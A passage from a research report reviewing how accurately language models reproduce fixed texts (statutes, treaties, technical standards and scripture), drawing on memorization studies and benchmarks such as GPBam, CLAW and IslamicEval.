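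| Method | Exact matches only | Near-verbatim matches included |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% under sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test for memorization finds less than a quarter of the memorized text that the broadest test finds. Part of the shortfall comes from using greedy decoding, and the rest comes from counting only exact matches. For example, an exact-match test would miss a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a model reproduced at least 78% of the time with a space after a dash as the only difference.

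Nobody had measured this thoroughly before because the number of possible variants is enormous. Changing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion variants. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search to find the probable ones and added up their probabilities. The total is a minimum because the search may miss some.

In the Llama 2 family, near-verbatim matching revealed 76 additional passages of *The Great Gatsby* in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter one. For 80% of those 1,606, the model could not have produced the exact text, because sampling was limited to the forty most probable tokens and at least one correct token was not among them. The larger model had therefore learned many more passages, but many of them in slightly wrong versions that differed from the book in spelling, punctuation and small points of syntax.

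For a fixed text, the right figure lies somewhere between the exact and near-verbatim columns. Normalization would ignore an extra space but still count "may" in place of "shall" as an error, whereas the near-verbatim measure accepts both because each is well within its five permitted edits.

### Memory or good prediction?

Models can reproduce a text word for word in different ways. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorized text into three kinds, by analogy with human memory. Models *recite* passages that occur very often in the training data, *reconstruct* passages that follow a predictable template, and *recollect* passages that they have seen only rarely. In legal texts, a model might recite a famous constitutional clause, reconstruct "This Act may be cited as" from the many other acts that begin this way, and occasionally recollect a rarely quoted subsection. *Guess or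 Recall?* (2025) tests whether software can sort memorized text into such categories and adds a category for guesses.

This classification covers only outputs that match the training data. But a model that can correctly complete a statute from a template will also apply the template where the legislature didn't follow it, producing a fluent misquotation. Elsewhere in this report, *reconstruction* therefore means producing a plausible wording without having stored the sequence, whether or not the wording is correct.

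One way to separate memory from prediction is to ask what the model would have written if it had never seen the text. Researchers call the difference *counterfactual memorization*:

$$\text{memorization of } x = \text{accuracy on } x \text{ after training with } x \;-\; \text{accuracy on } x \text{ after training without } x$$

Properly measuring how much a model relies on memory means training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical for large ones. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a simpler test, giving passages from GPT-Neo's training data to a GPT-2 model of similar size that had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for GPT-Neo. Those it completed were mainly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, so most of GPT-Neo's success must have come from memory.

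In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) trained two copies of a partly trained Pythia model further on the same data, one with new passages inserted at regular intervals and one without. The copy trained without the passages still correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other had memorized, because those tokens followed from ordinary knowledge of the language.

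Their other experiments also suggest that word-for-word memory depends on general language ability. Later, better versions of a model memorized more of a passage during extra training than earlier versions did, even though they saw it equally often. Models also usually memorized natural passages better than the same words in random order. If a model simply stored strings, word order shouldn't matter much.

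Huang and colleagues then replaced parts of a model's internal representation of a passage's opening with values from an unrelated text, to see which later words would change as the model recited the passage. Many of them stayed the same. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket and not on the words that had triggered the recitation. They conclude that a model may store information about only some of the tokens and fill in the others as it would in any text. The experiments used small models, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far this holds for current models.

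If it does hold, a model that fills gaps with ordinary language should be most likely to misquote a text where a drafter or translator made an unusual choice, such as an archaic verb form, or "and" in a list where most laws would have "or". Those are often the words that a lawyer or scholar wants quoted.

### Famous verses and obscure subsections

This is why a model may reproduce John 3:16 perfectly and fail on a subsection of a tax law. The verse occurs in sermons, on posters, in other books and in many online Bibles, while the subsection may exist only on a government website and in a few legal databases. Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, similarly found that GPT-3.5 reproduced longer stretches of best-selling novels that had more editions and reader reviews. Their study had no control texts that the model couldn't have seen, a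 weakness that Cooper and colleagues criticize in early work of this kind. Still, the link with popularity fits the rest of the evidence.

Copies of a text that appear in other works can also help a model memorize it. When Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which it hadn't trained on, it could continue only four short stretches. One consisted of passages Coates quotes from the King James Bible, and another came from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had presumably learned these elsewhere.

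For the same reason, a model's memorization of a single text can be very uneven. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain quotations popular online, but several had memorized little else of the book. Constitutions and treaties probably have much-quoted lines too, so a model's perfect reproduction of those lines is little evidence that it can reproduce the articles in between.

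Huang and colleagues think a model of the size they tested is very unlikely to store an obscure subsection after seeing it once. After one exposure, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce about 12 tokens of a passage at best, and fewer in conditions closer to normal training. Of the 6% of memorized passages that seemed to be rare in the training data, 54% were templates whose variable parts appeared in the prompt, and 21% were slight variants of other text, which a simple search for copies would miss. The rest continued number sequences or combined common patterns. Much of what looks like recall of a rare text may therefore be something else. Models with far more parameters may need fewer exposures, but they are still unlikely to be able to quote a text that has been online in one place for a year.

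### Competing versions

A very common text can still be hard to quote if it circulates in several versions. Carlini and colleagues (2022) checked whether a model's output occurred anywhere in its training data, not only in the passage that supplied the prompt. For passages with 100 copies, 32.6% of outputs occurred somewhere in the training data, but only 15.8% matched the expected continuation. About half of the copied outputs were therefore accurate copies of a continuation other than the expected one.

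Models can also blend memorized texts. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports cases in which ChatGPT merged two texts into one, for example by combining real parts of the GPL and MIT software licences into a licence that doesn't exist.

A model trained on two Bible translations could easily mix them. Suppose the translations differ at three points in a verse, and 70% of the copies in the training data follow the first. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards these proportions. If the model sampled the wording at each point independently, it would produce the first translation 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), the second 3% of the time, and a mixture 63% of the time. Real models mix translations less often because the wording at the first point makes the rest of the same translation more likely, but this only works if the words so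 far are distinctive enough to tell the translations apart.

Amended statutes pose a further problem because judgments, textbooks and commentaries may have been copying the old wording for twenty years and the new wording for only a few months. Unless something in the prompt points to the new version, a model is more likely to quote the old one. More repetition doesn't help, since it strengthens whichever version people have copied most.

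### Why a number is a harder cue than the opening words

Most of these studies prompt a model with the beginning of the passage, but people who want a fixed text usually ask for it by name or number, such as Article 5 or Psalm 23. A model that can continue a passage from its opening words may not be able to reproduce it when given only the name or number.

Small changes in a prompt can greatly affect how much memorized text a model reproduces. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 only "3.14159", greedy decoding produced the first 25 digits of π correctly. With "pi is 3.14159", it produced 799, so the first prompt had retrieved only some of the digits stored in the model's weights.

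The opening words of a passage are an excellent cue because they come right before the rest in every copy. Many pages that quote a verse leave out its number or put it after the verse. When the number comes after, a model learning to predict the next token gets practice in naming the verse from its words, but not in producing the words from the name. References are also less distinctive than words. Thousands of laws have a section 12, and legislatures sometimes renumber sections. Bible references have less of this problem because "John 3:16" means the same verse in almost every edition.

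When the model is given only a number, the first few words are therefore the hardest to reproduce. Once it gets those right, the rest is easier, because those words serve as the same kind of cue that the extraction studies supply. If it gets them wrong, it continues from the wrong words.

Karamolegkou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the beginning of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. The model got the first sentence right and invented the rest. When they asked specifically for the second line, it gave a sentence about a man turning eighty-two. They take this as a sign that the model had memorized the text and needed a better prompt to reproduce it. But the second line they quote from the novel is worded differently, so the example shows at most that the model had memorized the birthday.

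They also found that identifying a passage by its location can be ambiguous. When asked for the first line of *Pinocchio*, GPT-3.5 gave the famous sentence about a piece of wood, which comes a few lines into the book. A request for "Article 5" can also be unclear, since the heading and the later paragraphs may or may not be included.

Users who know how a passage begins can make it easier for the model to reproduce by typing the first words along with the reference. Ahmed and colleagues used a similar method with the chatbots they tested, which normally answer a message instead of continuing it. They combined an opening sentence with an instruction to continue exactly as in the original. The opening words also help select the version. "Exodus 20:13" could refer to any translation, but "Thou shalt" rules out most modern ones.

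## Recall of statutes, treaties and technical standards

Most of the evidence on memorization so far comes from novels and web pages. Recitation tasks test recall of legal text directly by naming a provision and asking for its exact words. For one such task in GPBam, Zubaer and colleagues gave 32 models only the name of a German federal law and a provision number, such as section 154 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, and asked for the current wording. The models had no documents or search results to copy from.

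The task has two sets of 100 provisions. The exam set contains those that the benchmark's model exam answers cite most often, many from the Code of Administrative Court Procedure, the Civil Code and the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The court set contains those that appear in the most German court decisions, mainly from the codes of civil and administrative procedure and the Civil Code. The table gives average ROUGE-L scores, multiplied by 100, for eight of the models. The last column gives their scores out of 100 for writing exam essays without access to the law.

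| Model | Exam set | Court set | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 50.5 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.1 | 34.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.1 | 36.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.7 | 17.4 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

Mistral Large did best among the models with downloadable weights. The median model scored only about 21 on the exam set and 17 on the court set. Any two German provisions share some words, such as *der* and *und*, in the same order, so the lowest scores may reflect no recall. Recall is improving quickly. DeepSeek's V3 model from March 2025 scored 25.0 on the exam set, V3.2 from the end of that year scored 33.8, and V4 Flash scored 50.8 with less than half as many parameters.

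These are average ROUGE-L scores, so Claude Opus 5's 90.0 doesn't mean that it recited 90% of the provisions correctly. The prompt allowed models to summarize a provision when they couldn't give its exact wording, and summaries earn partial credit, so a model could score 25 without quoting any provision.

There is a further small doubt about Claude Opus 5's result because it was the only model run inside an agent program, which added its own instructions. Zubaer and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the model had opened only the file with the prompt.

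A model should also know these provisions best, which Zubaer and colleagues chose because exam answers and judges cite them often. Together the two sets make up at most 0.2% of the federal provisions in the reference text. They contain no state law, although state law accounts for 38.7% of the provisions that the exam answers cite. Scores on a random sample of German law would almost certainly be lower.

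Even among well-known provisions, the number of court citations predicts recall poorly. Of the 32 models, 21 scored lower on the court set than on the exam set, while Claude Opus 5 scored 15 points higher on the court set. One possible reason is that newspapers and schoolbooks quote the Basic Law, but hardly anyone outside a courtroom quotes the rules on costs.

### Does reciting the law help a model apply it?

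The essays respond to 81 practice cases for the German state examination, which allows students four hours per case. Three language models graded every essay against a reference solution, and each essay received the median grade. Models that recited the exam set better also wrote better essays. The rank correlation was 0.92 for the exam set and 0.81 for the court set, where 1 would mean that both tasks put the models in the same order.

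The correlation between recitation and essay scores may partly reflect general ability, since a general index of model ability predicted essay scores nearly as well, at 0.85. But after Zubaer and colleagues controlled for that index, the correlation with recitation was still 0.75 for the exam set and 0.64 for the court set, which suggests that something specific to law is also involved.

The ability to recite statutes may not be what makes a model better at legal argument. Training on more German legal writing could improve both skills without either causing the other, because that writing includes more copies of the statutes as well as more commentary, judgments and worked examples. Mistral Large had the third-best recitation scores, but its essays were only slightly better than those of GPT-5 mini, which could recite very little.

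Zubaer and colleagues tested whether poor recall lowers scores by giving seven of the models the full text of 91% of the provisions cited in the reference solution. The rest were missing from their collection. Essay scores rose by 2 to 6 points. When three models received only the names of the provisions, their scores changed by less than a point, which suggests that the gains came from the wording itself. Supplying the text to all seven models should have narrowed the gaps between them if poor recall were the main reason weaker models scored lower, but the gaps grew slightly. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47.9 with the text, while Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 without it. Even with the text, no model cited more than 41% of the provisions it needed.

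In practice, software has to find the relevant law first. Eight search methods found only 3.5% to 9.6% of the needed provisions when they could return ten passages, and at most 23.9% when they could return fifty. The largest gain in essay score was 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any method. The instructions to the models also changed when they received legal text, so the score changes don't perfectly isolate the effect of the text.

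In one of the better methods, a language model predicted which provisions were relevant and software looked them up by number, without any search. This found 9.0% of the relevant provisions, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary search combining keywords and meaning. A model may well be able to name a provision that it can't recite, which is a reason to let software supply the wording.

The small gains in essay scores are weak evidence of how accurately the models quote. The graders assessed legal analysis, and an essay could apply a rule correctly while misquoting it. Copying section 154 when given its text is also a much easier task for a model than deciding whether it applies.

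### Chinese statutes and their dated versions

GPBam tests only recall of the current wording. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models can tell versions apart. It covers all 306 national statutes of China in 424 dated versions, divided into 64,849 entries down to the level of subparagraphs. Ten models had to recite a provision when given its law, date and number, and to give a provision's number when shown its text. Developers have since replaced all ten models, so the scores do not describe current ones.

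ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro was the best model at locating provisions, naming the right article 58.8% of the time. Two DeepSeek models scored about 56%, and the next best, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, scored 24.1%. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy for the paragraph was about a third of accuracy for the article. Chinese statutes number articles and subparagraphs but not the paragraphs in between, so identifying a paragraph requires recalling the layout of the whole article and counting. Low scores don't prove that a model hasn't memorized the text, because the task requires going from the words to the number, while a printed statute puts the number first.

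Recitation was poor as well. Doubao did best, with an average ROUGE-L of 0.555 and an average edit distance of 47.8 characters. Xu and colleagues interpret the edit distance as about one wrong character in eleven. That would require the average provision to have more than 500 characters, but their printed examples have fewer than 200. An error rate that low would also be hard to reconcile with a ROUGE-L of 0.555, so the real rate was probably much higher.

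OpenAI's GPT-4o was evidently reconstructing legal provisions from their gist. On BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, it scored 0.592 and Doubao scored 0.808. On BLEU, which counts short word sequences that match exactly, GPT-4o scored 0.018 and Doubao scored 0.451. A user who knows roughly what a law says would find an answer like GPT-4o's convincing.

Chinese models took the top four places on both tasks, presumably because they trained on more Chinese legal text. But a national focus doesn't guarantee good recall. In GPBam, Soofi-S-Isar, which a German consortium trained with extra German text, scored 26.2 on the exam set, only slightly more than a Qwen model of similar size. A model adapted to German tax law scored 14.0.

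The ability to recite also correlated with better legal analysis in China, but less strongly than in Germany. Doubao, the best reciter, ranked seventh of ten models at analysing cases from the Supreme People's Court.

### How recitations go wrong

Xu and colleagues illustrate the errors with answers from DeepSeek-R1, but they don't count how often each kind of error occurred. Most of the wrong answers they show read like law, and several consist largely of real law.

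The model often added text from elsewhere in the same statute. When asked for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which forbids pedestrians to climb barriers or force vehicles to stop, it gave all of Article 62 and then the correct text of Article 63. Blending clauses from different articles is more dangerous. Article 45 of the Advertising Law requires site operators and telecom companies to stop illegal advertisements that they know about. DeepSeek-R1 recited it correctly but continued, after a semicolon, with the fines from Article 64. Both parts are in the statute, but a reader would wrongly conclude that Article 45 sets the penalty.

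In another case, the model correctly recited Article 172 of the Criminal Procedure Law, then appended an inaccurate version of sentences about seized property from Article 234. In the model's version the property goes to the court, but under the law it goes to the state treasury.

Some changes were much smaller. Under Article 20 of the Patent Law, the "procedures, time limits" and other details of a confidentiality review follow State Council rules. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "specific measures" instead. The State Council keeps the same general role, but the sentence no longer mentions time limits, which could matter in a dispute over a deadline.

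DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes gave the wrong paragraph or version of a law. When asked for the third paragraph of an article, it gave the fourth, and when asked for the 2017 wording of the Civil Procedure Law, it gave text from an older version. Some of its output was made up. For Article 48 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which allows foreigners with permanent residence to live and work in China, it produced a rule about travellers stranded by natural disasters, traffic accidents or equipment failure.

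Finally, the model refused some requests. Xu and colleagues count these refusals as failures because the statutes are public. But refusing to recite a fixed text is much better than inventing one, and several of these laws were recent enough that they may postdate the model's training data. Its stated reasons were unreliable, though. It refused to recite a tariff law of April 2024 because its knowledge supposedly ended in July 2024, three months after the law's date. OpenAI's o1 came last at placing provisions partly because it often answered that it didn't know, which an accuracy score treats the same as a wrong number.

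Web search didn't reliably solve the version problem. Xu and colleagues asked Doubao, with search switched on, for Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law as it stood in June 2017. It returned Article 11 of the original 1989 law, which had become Article 12 in a 2014 revision. They also asked DeepSeek-R1, again with search on, for Article 82 of the Securities Law as of August 2014, a one-sentence ban on trading with misappropriated public funds. It retrieved a page dated 1998 and gave a long provision on company takeovers, after its reasoning noted the date but concluded that the wording had probably stayed the same.

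People struggle with this too. The paper's discussion of the Administrative Litigation Law example goes back and forth on whether the reference answer was Article 11 or Article 12 at the time.

A model can also reproduce old wording from memory. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a model, prompted with a few words ending in "Rule 702 which", continued with the US federal rule on expert witnesses, including the phrase "will assist the trier of fact". Rulemakers changed "assist" to "help" in 2011 and amended the rule again in 2023. The continuation may have been right for the document the prompt came from, but someone who wanted the current rule would have received an accurate quotation of an outdated version.

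### Older results and less-copied laws

In 2023, models could hardly recite Chinese law. *LawBench* (2023) reports memorization scores out of 100 of 35.3 for GPT-4, 25.9 for ChatGPT and 1.2 for the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1. Each score averages a recitation task with a test of legal knowledge, so the scores don't measure recitation alone. Xu and colleagues criticize the benchmark because its questions don't specify the version of the law.

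Developers can train a model further on statutes, and *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) has 3,165 recitation questions in a format suited to such training. But training a model on legal questions doesn't by itself teach it the wording of the law. *GRACE* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about Canadian acts with the text provided. When the researchers removed the text, the share of the model's citations that the act didn't support rose from 19.5% to 83.2%.

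There is less evidence on recent and rarely copied laws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without web access. Four of the ten hardest written questions concern one statute, Law 2220 of 2022 on conciliation, and the answers scored about 0.1 out of 1 for correctness. One would expect such low scores for a recent law that few websites have copied yet.

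These questions test recall of citations, though, not of wording. One asks which article "of the law" sets out the requirements for a conciliator, and the expected answer is Article 28. The question doesn't name the law, so a model trained mostly on text about earlier conciliation rules could easily answer from those. A model might also be able to reproduce the text of Article 28 but not give its number. The scores are consistent with poor recall of recent laws but don't measure it.

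Manrique and colleagues also had a language model check 5,140 citations in the answers. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% cited a provision that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% right and the weakest model 23.1%. Checking only that a cited article exists would therefore catch very few of the errors, so the reader also has to compare the article's text with the claim.

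Asking several models and trusting the majority would not help much either. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Results on American case law fit the idea that widely discussed texts are easier to recall. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which four models, including GPT-4, made fewer errors about prominent cases and did worse on local courts than on the Supreme Court. But they did badly on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., one of the most influential in the country. The questions were mostly about facts such as who wrote an opinion, so the results support the idea only indirectly.

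### Treaties, constitutions and technical standards

None of these benchmarks tests the wording of treaties or technical standards. The Colombian one includes a question about a trade agreement with the United States, but only about the date it took effect. Constitutions have slightly better coverage because GPBam's exam set includes articles of the Basic Law, although the averages combine them with ordinary statutes. For treaties and technical standards, one has to infer recall from how the texts circulate.

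The US Constitution should be close to the best case for verbatim recall. It is short and free to copy, and countless books and websites reproduce it. Amendments go at the end and leave the original words in place, so old copies are still accurate, though they lack later amendments. India's constitution is many times longer, and Parliament has amended it more than a hundred times, often by changing the articles themselves, so older copies of those articles are now wrong.

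Treaties probably vary even more than statutes in how widely they are reproduced. The United Nations Charter is in most international law textbooks, while a tax treaty between two small countries may exist only in official databases. Many tax treaties follow a template from the OECD, so a language model could reconstruct most of an obscure one from the others. But it could miss what the two governments negotiated differently, such as a 10% limit on dividend tax instead of 15%.

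Multiple language versions further divide the copies of a text. The European Union's treaties are equally authentic in 24 languages, but far more people quote them in English than in Estonian. A model asked for an article in Estonian may translate the English text it has memorized instead of quoting the official Estonian text.

However, multiple versions of a text may not always harm recall. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* found many legal and liturgical texts among the passages that a model had memorized despite seeing few exact copies. The paper conjectures that the model had learned the small differences in translation or numbering between versions. If so, near-copies can help a model learn a specific version, rather than only pulling it towards the most common one.

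Renumbering affects treaties as well as statutes. The European ban on anti-competitive agreements was Article 85 in the 1957 treaty, then Article 81, and is now Article 101. Decades of judgments quote it under the old numbers. Today's Article 85 is about Eurojust, an agency for cooperation between prosecutors. A model asked for "Article 85 of the EU treaty" might give either text, and both would look equally authoritative.

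Technical standards differ from law mainly in who can read them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells its standards, so few public websites should have the full text of a current one, regardless of who may legally copy it. Free previews usually include the scope and definitions. A model may therefore quote the opening of a standard accurately but reconstruct rather than recall the requirements, which are the part an engineer needs.

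By contrast, anyone can download and republish internet standards. Thousands of them contain nearly the same paragraph, which explains that words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" have defined meanings. The paragraph probably appears in training data often enough for models to recite it. A 2017 revision added that the words carry these meanings only in capitals, so the paragraph now has two official forms. A model could easily put the older form into a document that needs the newer one.

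Building codes combine most of these problems. Publishers issue new editions every few years, and cities and states adopt them with local changes. Related codes can also give different numbers in nearly identical sentences. The International Building Code generally limits the height of a stair riser to 7 inches, while its companion code for houses allows 7¾ inches. Much of what engineers look up is in tables, and a table of permitted loads has hardly any grammar to help a model predict the next value, so a model that hasn't memorized the table has to guess every number in it.

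## Recall of scripture

Scripture should be easier for a model to recall than most law. The Bible and the Qur'an are much shorter than a national legal code and are not amended, and believers have put many copies online. The most detailed evidence on the Qur'an comes from the data behind IslamicEval 2025. The organizers needed real misquotations for the competing teams to find and correct, so they collected many model answers and had every quotation checked.

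Mubarak and colleagues put 251 Arabic questions about Islam to six model set-ups and told each set-up to cite evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. One question was about the evidence that prophets and messengers do not know the unseen. Experts in Islamic studies then marked the 6,808 passages that the models had presented as quotations. They checked verses against the Uthmani text and hadiths against the six collections that Sunni Muslims consider most reliable.

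| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained further by the Fanar team | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| The same model with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

All of these models are much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, so the table doesn't show how well a current chatbot quotes the Qur'an. The top three rows show models built or adapted for Arabic, whereas Llama 3.1 is a general model.

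Llama 3.1 quoted more than two hadiths per answer, and only three of the 564 were correct. Qwen3 was nearly as inaccurate but quoted only 55 hadiths, so its readers would have seen far fewer false ones.

With retrieval, the Gemma model's average answer grew from 153 words to 742 and quoted about three times as many verses. A smaller share of the verses were wrong, but the number of wrong verses per answer rose from about 0.8 to 1.2. Wrong hadiths fell from 0.9 to 0.7 per answer, so the total number of misquotations per answer rose slightly.

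These percentages aren't comparable with the scores for statutes either, because the models chose what to quote. A model asked for evidence on patience can pick a verse that appeared thousands of times in its training data. ALLaM would probably score below 84% if asked for randomly selected verses by number.

### Why hadiths are harder than verses

Mubarak and colleagues attribute the lower hadith scores to the size and variety of the collections, and variety probably matters more. The same saying of the Prophet can appear in several collections in slightly different words, and websites add looser versions. A hundred copies of a saying spread across ten wordings give a model much less training on any one wording than a hundred identical copies of a verse.

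The checking method may have widened the gap a little, because a genuine hadith that appears only outside the six collections could have counted as an error.

A smaller difficulty specific to the Qur'an is that many of its verses begin alike, which makes their opening words a weaker cue for the rest. *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* reports that 1,030 verses, or 16.5%, share their first four words with at least one other verse. "O you who believe" opens 88 verses in 20 chapters. Those words don't identify the verse, so a model that has written them has to rely on the verse number or the topic of the question. If the model links these only weakly to the right verse, it can continue into the wrong one while still writing only words that are in the Qur'an.

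### A Bible test from 2024

In December 2024, Ben Kaiser tested 11 models on six Bible tasks, five of which asked for exact wording. The models are now out of date, but the published results include every wrong answer, so they are useful for seeing how recall fails. NIV is the New International Version, a popular modern translation, and KJV is the King James Version.

| Task | Translation | Models that passed |
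|---|---|---|
| Recite John 3:16 | NIV | 10 of 11 |
| Recite Obadiah 1:16 | NIV | 3 of 11 |
| Give the verse that follows a quoted verse of 2 Chronicles | KJV | 7 of 11 |
| Recite Lamentations 3:19–24 | KJV | 8 of 11 |
| Recite the whole of Romans 6 | KJV | 10 of 11 |
| Name the verse about the earth being filled with knowledge of God's glory | none | 11 of 11 |

Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every test. They were the largest or most capable models tested from their families. Every model could name the verse about God's glory, including Llama 3.1 8B, which failed four of the five recitations.

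More models could recite a chapter of Romans, about 500 words long, from the King James Version than could recite the single verse Obadiah 1:16 from the NIV. Length evidently matters less than how well a model has memorized the text. The models may have memorized the chapter better because Romans is one of the most quoted books of the New Testament, or because anyone in the United States can republish the King James Version, while the NIV is under copyright. The test can't separate these explanations because the Obadiah verse is both obscure and taken from the NIV. Asking for the same verse in both translations would have helped.

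Most of the failures on Obadiah were small. In the NIV, the verse begins "Just as you drank on my holy hill", and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 changed only "drank" to "have drunk". Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same change and dropped "Just". Llama 3.3 gave the preceding verse almost word for word. The smallest Llama produced an unrelated sentence about the destruction of the city of Tahpanhes.

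Models can also confuse similar lines. In the King James Version, Lamentations 3:21 ends "therefore have I hope", and verse 24 has "therefore will I hope in him". Gemini 1.5 Flash put "therefore will I hope" in the earlier verse and omitted the words "to my mind". The smallest Llama began the same passage with the opening of the chapter, 18 verses too early, and then switched to a verse from Job about flesh clothed with worms. In both books, a speaker laments his suffering in the first person, so the switch is easy to miss.

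The same model reproduced Romans 6 with three changes, one of which replaced "it in the lusts thereof" with "the same". A reader following along in a printed Bible would notice the changes, but few people would check a 500-word passage that had been right for the first 200 words.

Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024), a summary of Kaiser's post, reports that he set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. The models therefore produced the most probable token at each step, so their errors did not come from random sampling. He concluded that larger models were more reliable but still recommended an actual Bible for precise text.

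### How two translations become one quotation

The only failure on John 3:16 mixed two translations. Llama 3.3 wrote "his one and only begotten Son", combining the NIV's "his one and only Son" with the King James Version's "his only begotten Son". The model probably switched translations at "only", because the next word is "Son" in the NIV but "begotten" in the many copies of the King James Version. After "begotten", it returned to the NIV for the rest of the verse.

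GPT-4o mini did something similar with Obadiah. It wrote "drink and swallow" where the NIV has "drink and drink" and the King James Version has "swallow down".

Two translations of a verse can be blended without any visible join. For example, the King James Version and the American Standard Version of 1901, both in the public domain, differ at four points in 1 Corinthians 13:13.

| Point in the verse | King James Version | American Standard Version |
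|---|---|---|
| First word | And | But |
| After "faith, hope" | charity | love |
| After "these three" | but | and |
| Last word | charity | love |

Suppose a user asks for the King James Version, and the model gets each of the four words right with the following probabilities, given that it got the earlier ones right: 0.98, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.99. These numbers are made up, but the second should be the lowest, because most modern translations have "love" and people quote them at weddings. The probability of a correct verse is then

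$$0.98 \times 0.85 \times 0.97 \times 0.99 \approx 0.80$$

If the model writes "love" at the second point, it will very likely write "love" again at the end, because a verse that lists faith, hope and love rarely ends with charity. If it also keeps the King James "but", it produces "And now abideth faith, hope, love" followed by "but the greatest of these is love". With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99 for those last two choices, this blend accounts for about 14 of the 20 percentage points of error.

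The blend is consistent and grammatical, and every short phrase in it comes from a real Bible, so searching for part of it would seem to confirm the wording. Changing "abideth" to "abide" would make it match the New King James Version, a third translation that the user didn't ask for.

If the user doesn't name a translation, "love" may well be the more probable word at the second point. Greedy decoding would then produce the blend every time, so asking again wouldn't reveal the problem.

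A language model can blend translations when reproducing any scripture that people read in several translations, including the Qur'an in English. This can't happen with the Qur'an in Arabic because the text is not a translation, although a model could still mix different canonical readings.

### YouVersion's 15%

The most widely repeated figure for Bible misquotation is Gruenewald's 15% for the best model. In an interview reprinted by the Australian Prayer Network as *AI’s Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%*, he says this minimum applies even to the most popular and most indexed versions, and that some models misquote as much as 60% of the time. Israel365 News repeated both numbers in March 2026.

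YouVersion doesn't appear to have published a method for these figures. The interview doesn't specify the models, the translations, the number of passages or whether the models could search the web. Some of the errors, according to the interview, involve commas or small shifts in wording. If YouVersion counts a missing comma as a misquotation, the share of quotations with a wrong word could be much lower than 15%.

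The unit used to measure errors matters as much as the treatment of punctuation. If 15% of verses contain an error and the errors are independent, a ten-verse reading will be free of errors only about 20% of the time, compared with 85% if the 15% rate applies to whole readings.

The claim doesn't conflict with Kaiser's results, even though three of his models made no mistakes. A model that misquotes 15% of passages would still get all five recitations right about 44% of the time (0.85^5). It also doesn't necessarily conflict with Sanger's experience that models quote the Bible very accurately, since he tells his models to look up doubtful passages and may not count every comma. YouVersion has better access to authorized Bible texts than almost anyone, so its numbers may well be sound, but nobody outside the company can check them or tell whether a newer model does better.

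The evidence is firmer that models memorize parts of the King James Version. The passage in Ta-Nehisi Coates's book that Microsoft's Phi 4 could continue comes from Deuteronomy 15, and Cooper and colleagues found that the other models they tested had also strongly memorized it. Deuteronomy 15 is less famous than John 3:16, but Coates put the passage at the head of a widely read essay on reparations, so it may have been copied online much more often than the chapters around it.

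### The newest models

Tests of whether the strongest 2026 models can quote scripture word for word are hard to find. IslamicEval held a second edition this year, and its *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* describes this edition as more fine-grained. It separates a hadith's text from its chain of narrators and its claimed source, so a correct saying with an invented chain no longer has to be marked simply right or wrong. *Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for teams to submit their systems. The organizers don't seem to have published results yet. Teams could only use models with up to 13 billion parameters, so the rankings will mostly show how well small systems check quotations.

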